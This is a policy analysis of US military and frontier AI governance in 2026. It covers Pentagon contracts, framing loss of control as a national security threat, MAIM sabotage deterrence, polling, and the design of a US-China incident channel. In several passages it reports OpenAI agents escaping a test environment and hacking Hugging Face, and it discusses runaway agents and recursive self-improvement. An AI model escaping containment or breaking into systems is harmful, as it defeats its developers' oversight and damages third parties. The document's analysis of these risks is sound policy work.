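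OpenAI's arrangement suggests that AI companies can keep some limits on military use if the Pentagon accepts them. According to TechNode Global, OpenAI says its model on GenAI.mil keeps its safety systems and won't direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he wrote it hours after his own company lost its Pentagon business. Outsiders can't check either claim. TechNode Global also cites a Reuters report on draft rules that would require any AI company selling to the government to grant an irrevocable license for all legal purposes, which would leave future suppliers little to negotiate.

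Anthropic regained some influence because the government wanted its Mythos model. By mid-April, Amodei was meeting senior White House officials about it, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports. This was less than two months after Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A model that no other developer can match gives a company more bargaining power than a carefully written contract, but that advantage may last only a few months.

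### Which routes remain

Advocates of more caution in military AI now have almost no chance of changing executive policy. The Political Declaration's working groups have stopped, the United States did not join the A Coruña text, and the Pentagon treats many safeguards as delays. Congress is the best remaining route. It can set conditions on the $54 billion and on the new command, and senators can question the nominee to lead the command. These are ordinary parts of the defense budget process, so a small team with contacts on the armed services committees could work on them now. The team would be competing with a department that wants few conditions and many contractors that want the money.

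The White House is easier to approach about frontier AI than it was in 2025, although it mostly offers voluntary agreements. State regulators offer binding rules, as long as Congress doesn't suspend them. A team working on frontier AI therefore has at least two parts of government to approach if one becomes unreceptive, while a team working on military AI depends heavily on Congress.

A promise from this White House could be short-lived. Biden's order lasted about 15 months and the October 2024 memorandum about 19. A later president could revoke Trump's policies too, and Trump might reverse them himself before an election, as his treatment of Anthropic shows.

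Short-lived commitments can still be worth having. Suppose an executive commitment and a law are each certain to last one year, after which the commitment has a 50% chance of surviving each further year and the law has a 95% chance. Over five years, the commitment would be in force for an average of 1.9 years and the law for 4.5. If the two were equally strict, a team should prefer the commitment only if its chance of getting the commitment adopted were more than about 2.3 times its chance of getting the law passed.

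The comparison changes for someone who expects most of the danger within three years. The commitment would then be in force for 1.75 years and the law for 2.85. If the law took a year longer to pass, it would be in force for only 1.95 years and its advantage would almost disappear, so a team that could get a commitment soon should usually take it. This assumes that companies or agencies would do the same things under either, which favors the commitment because it is voluntary and carries no penalties.

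A team can also try to get the same wording into rules that last longer. If the companies publish specific standards for internal controls in January under the White House Accord, New York's regulator could use them when deciding what a safety framework should contain. On the military side, Congress could write the directive's weapon reviews into the annual defense bill, so that neither the Barrier Removal Board nor the next defense secretary could waive them without a vote.

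## Presenting loss of control as a national security threat

Advocates of frontier AI rules can try to widen their support by describing uncontrolled AI as a danger to the state. A senator who considers a company's poor model testing a problem for consumer regulators might react differently to a warning that the company's agents could break into military networks and that nobody could shut them down. This framing would also give defense officials and intelligence agencies a reason to care about rules for AI companies.

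Scholars of international relations call presenting an issue as a security threat "securitization." *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) explains that it succeeds only if the people making the case are credible and their audience accepts both the threat and an extraordinary response. The senator has to believe that the danger is real and that it justifies unusual powers over a private company.

Presenting loss of control as a national security threat could bring in money for testing, because a small share of the defense budget would pay for far more than civilian agencies can afford. Officials with clearances could test a model against classified knowledge of foreign cyberattacks, and companies might show these officials evidence that they would keep from the public. Congress also passes a defense bill every year with votes from both parties, so a rule attached to it doesn't have to pass alone. The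 section on nuclear safeguards became law this way, though it covers the government's own systems and not AI developers. Security laws also give the government power over companies, as when it restricted Fable 5 through export controls.

### The fullest statement of the case

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most complete argument for presenting loss of control as a national security threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They put loss of control beside two dangers that defense officials already plan for: competition between states, and terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

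Their main worry about control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. A country that starts one could gain an overwhelming lead or lose control of the resulting AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) goes further, arguing that even the country's allies should be alarmed, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten them too.

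The strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, which would require placing new duties on companies. Competitiveness includes making more chips at home and using more AI in the armed forces. Deterrence means threatening to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the others through AI. The strategy rejects a secret government crash program like the Manhattan Project, since rivals would probably notice it and try to stop it.

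Hendrycks and colleagues offer defense officials both tighter control of frontier AI development and faster adoption of military AI. This combination makes the plan easier for a defense ministry to accept, but someone who worries about both kinds of AI would have to accept more risk from military AI to reduce the risk from frontier development.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their deterrence proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Suppose China learns that an American company is about to hand its research over to AI. China might begin by spying on the project and warning the United States, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data center's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. If both countries expect this response, it should deter each of them from starting such a project. To make the threats less dangerous,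 governments would agree on what each step means, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals check that ordinary AI services are harmless.

Researchers at the think tank RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country that stops voluntarily loses its program just as surely as one that suffers an attack. A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage works, *V* the value of winning the race compared with stopping, and *K* whatever an attack costs beyond the loss of the program. Racing pays on average if

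(1 − *q*) × *V* > *q* × *K*

If *K* is zero, racing is still worthwhile for the country even when sabotage works 99% of the time. If sabotage works 80% of the time, *K* must exceed a quarter of *V* to deter the country. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threatened country would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down. They add that sabotage can delay a dangerous project even after the threat of it has failed. Both replies are reasonable, but delaying a project by attacking a nuclear-armed state is much worse than delaying it with a threat.

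Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that chips and data centers reveal little about better algorithms. He notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than competing American models. A government might miss a breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud service for one and attack. Fear of being attacked could push each side to attack first.

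False alarms would probably be common, because the event that spies are looking for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of starting a recursion in any year, that spies would notice 90% of the time, and that they would raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Nearly three-quarters of all alarms would be false:

(0.98 × 0.05) ÷ (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.73

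Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but blame this on the race itself. They think MAIM would help by encouraging inspections and regular communication. Inspections would reduce false alarms, but they would face the same obstacles as verifying computing limits. The target would also become harder to find as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

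David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to frontier development, objects that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption behind halting AI by force, which is that governments can detect and stop progress at some level of ability before AI becomes smarter than people, but nobody knows whether they can.

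It is also unclear when a country would have crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja draw it at fully autonomous research, not research in which AI assists people. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads could rise from about a quarter to 90% without any obvious point at which a rival should object. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line, as it has for cyberattacks on the American power grid. But the United States seems closer to the line than China, so a strict version of MAIM would threaten American companies first, and American officials have little reason to promote that.

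An outside policy team has little influence over whether states sabotage each other's AI projects. It could still use the national security argument in Washington to support oversight of internal deployment, because a government worried about recursive self-improvement in other countries also has good reason to want notice of it at home.

### Security without a race

Other security analysts argue for caution without relying on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe an all-out race as itself a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the country's AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

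Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, tries to show officials focused on competition that safety helps them compete. A country's advantage from AI is what it gains minus what it loses to accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that came second in the race to advanced AI could still end up ahead if it handled failures better. This argument works well for outages and hacks, such as a faulty agent taking down a bank, but less well for a permanent loss of control, because resilience speeds up recovery and no recovery would be possible.

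Some China hawks have also called for tighter rules. In *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026), Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, used the OpenAI agents' break-in to argue for stronger federal oversight. Siskind blamed decisions by people at the company, such as turning down the model's safety limits for the test. This argument doesn't depend on how far ahead China is, so it is hard to turn into an argument for developing AI faster.

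### Whether the framing persuades people

The best recent American comparison of wordings suggests that appealing to "national security" is a weak way to win public support for testing. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The question on national-security testing got the least support of eight questions about federal oversight, at 59%. The table shows support for four proposals by party.

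| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |
| Government national-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

The security wording was less popular than the safety wording with both parties, by 16 points among Democrats. However, the questions described different policies, and the institute didn't randomly assign people to different wordings, so the word "security" may not have caused the drop. Surveys that ask people to agree with a statement also tend to get high agreement, so the figures in the top row may be too high.

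An older experiment, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly assigned Americans to read different messages about AI. Some read that the country should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, but this message had little effect. Others read a warning, quoting Elon Musk, that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war. This warning reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. A similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking and appealed to common humanity had little effect, so the result may depend on details of the message. Neither warning mentioned losing control of AI, and the experiment took place years before ChatGPT.

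Real incidents may persuade people better than general framings. Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups for *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). In the first, an argument about the people who run AI companies convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The researchers then replaced it with the story of the Hugging Face hack, which had a sizable persuasive effect. Many participants had never heard of the hack and were horrified. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and also favored messages about dangers closer to everyday life, such as lost jobs, over messages about human extinction.

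Legislators matter more than the public for this strategy, but there is less evidence about them. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. As many offices engaged with stories about AI as with expert information, but the experiment measured engagement by clicks and webinar attendance. Nobody has shown that a security message changed a vote in Congress. The Senate's 99–1 vote against freezing state AI laws shows that large bipartisan majorities are possible, but that vote was mainly about the states' authority.

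A policy team could therefore tell the public about safety and actual incidents, and keep the security argument for committees that deal with defense. The team could test this cheaply by sending congressional defense staff two versions of the same briefing, one on safety and one on security, and comparing how many recipients of each ask for draft legislation.

### The same argument for speed

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the "biggest risk" from AI was China getting ahead. Mythos had already alarmed him by then, so his remark is a warning to advocates that an official can take both AI and national security seriously and still rank a Chinese lead above loss of control.

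*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports similar views from Congress. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that even a six-day lead matters, because a country could use it to find and fix security flaws before its rival exploited them. Anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to support Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days. Trump had postponed an executive order on voluntary model reviews because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead.

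These officials may be right about the stakes of a small lead if recursive self-improvement can widen it. But an article in Lawfare argues that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards because rivals copy digital technology so quickly. China also may not be running the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was built and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

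Voters seem less committed to winning the AI race. In June, 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that U.S. leadership in AI was extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that a majority would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race, so officials can cite a poll for either position.

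### What the framing could cost

The most serious drawback of this framing is that it speeds up the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", and that major AI companies have adopted this argument in their submissions to the government. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, for its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This tactic works equally well for bills that require AI testing and bills that exempt companies from it.

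The earlier example with invented numbers shows how little extra racing it would take to cancel the benefit. Suppose the security framing doubles the frontier team's effect on the chance of adoption, from 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. It then removes an extra 0.00025 of the total risk. If the campaign also raised the frontier risk by more than about one part in 2,800, it would do more harm than the extra good:

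0.00025 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.00036

Presenting loss of control as a national security threat could intensify the AI race, but one team's effect would be tiny, so this concern doesn't settle the question. The best reply to it is that officials were describing AI as a race before any safety campaigner arrived, and staying silent would leave the security argument to people who want faster AI development. That reply is convincing if the campaigner talks about models that disobey their own developers, but much weaker if the campaigner brings up China first to get a meeting.

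*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a more hopeful answer. In its model, a purely self-interested government prefers a moratorium once it expects loss of control to be harmful enough, so a campaign that raised this expectation in both countries would reduce racing. The paper cites expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutions as evidence that the expectation is rising. However, Bessent's remark shows that an official can worry about AI and still rank the dangers differently.

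Another drawback is secrecy, because security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw might then be unable to warn other developers whose models have it too. Legislators could require a public summary of each classified review, including whether the company fixed the problem, but agencies would still decide how much to disclose.

The framing could also bring AI laboratories under state control. The Cairo Review expects this to happen in stages, from mandatory reporting, through government permission for some training runs, to classified development and priority access for the state. It lists four things that could speed this up: a model with alarming abilities, a training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn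 already mentions "potential nationalization". Hendrycks and colleagues oppose nationalization, but officials who accept their description of the danger may still favor it.

State control could make loss of control more or less likely. A government could stop a dangerous training run without asking a company's shareholders, and merging rival laboratories would end the race between them. But state control would probably end visits by independent evaluators like METR, and put the people who want the models soonest in charge of checking them. China might see American laboratories as part of the US armed forces and respond by bringing its own laboratories closer to the state.

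Officials who treat AI as a security asset may exempt their own use of it. The public might support rules that cover this use too. In a seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people preferred safety to innovation in every area tested, and that their preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for policing or the workplace. But the Pentagon already puts speed ahead of alignment, and a security law written with its help would probably let it continue.

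### When the two agendas fit together

Work on military AI and frontier AI support each other when the threat is the model itself. An army that buys a misaligned model has a problem whether or not China has a better one. A policy team could ask the armed services committees to require misalignment tests for every frontier model the Pentagon buys, and developers would probably run many of the same tests on their civilian versions. Better protection of model weights against theft also helps both kinds of work, and few people in either field oppose it.

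The two agendas conflict when the threat is falling behind, because military AI then becomes part of the answer and delaying any frontier model seems to help the enemy. Before using the security argument, a team should read its proposal as Bessent or Mast would. If "China is ahead" would be a good reason to waive the rule, the team should rewrite the proposal or present it as a safety measure.

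## Where the United States and China can start

The American objection that a rule would let China get ahead is weaker if China accepts the same rule. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026, and expect to meet again in December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American and Chinese leaders have never met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). But people who want these meetings to reduce the danger from AI disagree about whether to start with nuclear and military AI or with frontier AI.

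### The case for each

Perry World House argued in November 2026 for starting with nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February, and China is becoming a third major nuclear power. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt treaties designed for two superpowers to cover three. But concern about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk, and Perry World House wants nuclear diplomacy to "piggyback" on that momentum. Its new project will look for proposals that China might accept.

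Ordinary arms control is unattractive to China because a treaty that froze warhead numbers would lock in its disadvantage. China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A promise about how each country uses AI in its warning systems would avoid this problem.

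However, Perry World House is trying to prevent nuclear war, which is only part of the loss-of-control problem. It argues that AI's military effects depend more on how organizations use the technology than on what any one model can do. This argument applies well to officers who trust a machine too much, but it gives little guidance on a misaligned model in a company's data center.

The case for starting with frontier AI is that both governments fear misuse and accidents, and can discuss them without revealing how their weapons work. Bessent's plans for talks with China are close to this view. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its account of the September summit, China also referred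 to jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI".

Frontier AI involves some military secrets, though fewer than military AI does. A model that finds security flaws can help a government's hackers, so an American agency that explained how it tests such a model might reveal what its own hackers can do. The agency could more safely explain how it checks whether a model obeys an order to stop.

### What the meetings produced

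| Meeting | AI in general | Military or nuclear AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | No agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | No new body or process | A statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plans for a protocol on powerful models | No joint commitment announced |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Faster work on military crisis communications, not specific to AI |
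| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Calls for more cooperation | An understanding on human involvement, according to Bessent |

The Geneva talks were the first between the two governments to deal only with AI. The American delegation complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without a second round. Six months after Geneva, however, the two countries agreed on the nuclear statement. This is the best evidence for starting with nuclear weapons, because it shows they could agree on a narrow promise soon after a broad discussion had achieved little.

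The Beijing summit shifted attention to frontier models. But in September the two governments announced commitments to an AI dialogue and an incident channel, and did not mention the protocol planned in May. The protocol may have become part of the dialogue, or officials may have dropped it.

In Washington, Xi asked for AI safeguards and Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he wanted to preserve the American lead. A channel for reporting incidents was easier for him to accept because it doesn't slow down any company.

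ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of their agreement, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "SI" where China wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November where China said "in". The similarity suggests that officials negotiated the wording. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

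The dialogue grew out of trade talks. The two sides held their first AI session under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The trade channel probably helped the dialogue start quickly, since Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng were already meeting about tariffs. It also means the officials in charge are better placed to discuss companies than nuclear warning systems.

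### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement, which differ in scope. The Chinese account is *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

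| Account | Wording | A single drone strike | A model used inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Covered | Not covered |
| Bessent, in the same interview | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Covered only if the strike is "major" | Not covered |
| Xinhua | The countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Covered in principle | Covered in principle |

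The Chinese version does not mention military action, and it presents human control as something Xi called for rather than a point the two leaders agreed on. It is vaguer than Bessent's account but broader, since it would apply to a company that lost control of a model.

Even Bessent's account would restrict very little. A general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, and a human would still have been involved in the "major" action. An officer who approved every target without review would also comply. A future text would restrict much more if it defined "major" by the number of people at risk and required enough time for a real decision.

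Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. China had already said that humans must control all relevant weapons, so Xi could have agreed to Bessent's version without changing Chinese policy. The leaders probably discussed the idea. But in September both governments published matching wording, and they haven't this time, which suggests an oral understanding at most.

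Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin that day, and the three adopted a "Declaration toward Peace" that commits their countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks, according to Open Magazine's *‘A nuclear war cannot be won’* (2026). The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment to start such talks, with clear instructions to officials, would be significant. The leaders have made the commitment, but Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that the meeting could at best begin a longer process.

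*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's main themes as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the danger of nuclear war. AI is not among them, but the nuclear talks could still take up AI in warning systems. However, Russia would be part of those talks, and it has opposed similar language elsewhere.

A session of the AI dialogue was scheduled for November 17, but as of early December there was no clear public sign that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, but the two governments should at least announce the meetings of a dialogue meant to make them less secretive.

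The next opportunity is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. That leaves room for a bilateral announcement on AI, but the presidents already have tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to discuss.

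### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan argues that the September steps are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't change the balance of AI power or limit what either country can develop, and nobody will verify or enforce them, but they could make an accident less likely to turn into a conflict. Bessent similarly described their purpose as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

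The United States and the Soviet Union used both approaches during the Cold War. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents that could cause a war, and in 1972 their navies agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. These agreements removed no weapons, unlike the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which needed inspectors.

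The hotline came 24 years before that treaty, so confidence-building can start long before countries agree to limits. It can also continue for years without leading to any. Advocates of an AI agreement should therefore value the incident channel because it might help contain accidents, and not assume that a limit on frontier models will follow.

The Cold War measures had an advantage over AI talks because both governments owned their nuclear weapons and could usually find out quickly when something had gone wrong. Private companies run most frontier models, so a government may learn about an incident from the press. Rivals can also see a warship approaching, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a runaway AI agent is attacking a computer network.

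### What an incident channel needs

Suppose a Chinese power company finds an intruder in its network and traces it to rented servers in Virginia. The intruder is an AI agent that escaped an American company's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they hacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials have to decide whether this is an accident or an American attack. A message explaining what the agent is, which servers it is using and how to block it could stop them from retaliating.

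The message helps only if they believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they start out thinking there is a 30% chance of an accident. They expect the United States to report 90% of real accidents, but also to claim an accident in 20% of deliberate attacks. Once a message arrives, the chance that it was an accident is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

If they think the United States would lie about 60% of its attacks, the figure is only 39%. Messages therefore need technical details that the other side can check, such as server addresses and the times of the intrusions.

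The same numbers show that a channel can make silence dangerous. If no message came, the chance of an accident would fall from 30% to about 5%:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.05

But Washington might be silent because the company hadn't told it anything. State laws require developers to report most incidents only to state officials, and give them at least three days to do it. The White House Accord requires no reports to the government. If an international channel has to work within hours, the United States needs a rule requiring companies to notify Washington just as quickly.

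The public statements on the channel leave most of its design open. They don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The two governments would need to define what counts as an incident. The 1971 agreement covered accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incidents that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI version could cover an agent that breaks into systems in the other country, or a weapon that fires without an order. An agent that escapes its developer but has so far harmed nobody abroad is a harder case. Someone worried about loss of control would want early warning of it, but the developer's government might prefer to keep it private.

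A very broad definition would cause serious alerts to be lost among minor ones. Most of the incidents in the Loss of Control Observatory's records would not warrant urgently alerting a minister. The two governments may also have different dangers in mind. Lonergan notes that China judges AI risks partly by whether they threaten the ruling party, so Beijing might want to report a model that spreads political material that American officials would consider protected speech.

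The channel also needs people on duty at all hours who understand AI and can reach someone with authority. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline send test messages every hour, so they know it works before a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union later added round-the-clock centers for routine notices about missiles, which gave their staff regular practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly urges Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking.

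Finally, each side needs to commit to answering the other. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The phone line didn't help because neither side had promised to answer it. The rules for the AI channel could require an acknowledgment within an hour and a fuller reply within a day. Both governments could also agree that reporting an accident is not an admission of guilt.

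Without that protection, officials will be tempted to hide embarrassing incidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the 1986 Chernobyl accident until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents. A serious AI incident could create a similar opportunity for agreement, and officials could act on it faster if someone had already drafted a text.

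### Obstacles

Chip controls are the most immediate obstacle to cooperation on frontier AI. The American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that Nvidia's H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy under license, though Chinese companies were ordering few. China could demand easier access to chips in return for sharing information about its models, and could easily do so in a dialogue that grew out of trade talks.

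A breakdown in trade could also stop the AI dialogue. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the current truce expires in January and that China recently complained about American economic restrictions. The relationship also depends heavily on the two presidents getting along. Their frequent meetings let them make decisions quickly, but a new administration could abandon the channel as easily as this one abandoned the Political Declaration's working groups.

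Chinese distrust makes both approaches harder, especially the military one. China has the smaller nuclear arsenal, so it has more to lose from revealing where its weapons are and how it would use them. Chinese officials have also long suspected that crisis hotlines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate near China.

China also wants AI for its own armed forces. Its 2019 defense white paper described war as moving toward "intelligentized" forms, and its latest five-year plan calls for it to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet in 2021 China warned that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation. The United States is likewise buying military AI as fast as it can while endorsing human control. Each government can therefore sincerely support the principle of human control and still resist any rule that would delay a useful weapon.

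American fear of losing the lead in AI mostly affects the talks on frontier AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent wants American laboratories to stay ahead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Reporting an accident does little to reduce that lead. Sharing test methods reduces it somewhat more, because a good test can also help a developer improve its model. A shared limit on training would reduce it far more, which is probably why neither government has announced one.

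### Which start has the better record

Frontier AI has a modest advantage based on the record. It has led to a recurring dialogue and a planned incident channel, both described in text that the two governments published. The nuclear approach produced the most specific promise, but in two years it has not led to talks on how to carry it out. The Shenzhen understanding might strengthen the case for military AI if a text is published, but for now it rests on one official's account.

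This is weak evidence that frontier AI is inherently easier to agree on. Bessent led the 2026 talks, and a Treasury secretary will naturally reach agreements about companies before ones about missiles. If defense officials had led the talks, the order might have been different. The frontier agreements are also untested, because nobody has publicly shown that the channel works. There is also no evidence in the record that either government is ready to accept limits on its most capable models.

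The choice between military and frontier AI matters less for the incident channel than for other proposals. According to Lonergan, American officials first proposed the channel for AI-related national security incidents, which could include a malfunctioning military drone as well as a company's escaped AI agent. A policy team could draft a definition of such incidents that covers both and test it with retired American and Chinese officials. Separately, people who already work on nuclear risk could try to add AI in early-warning systems to the agenda of the talks that the three presidents promised. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) confirms that those talks are planned.
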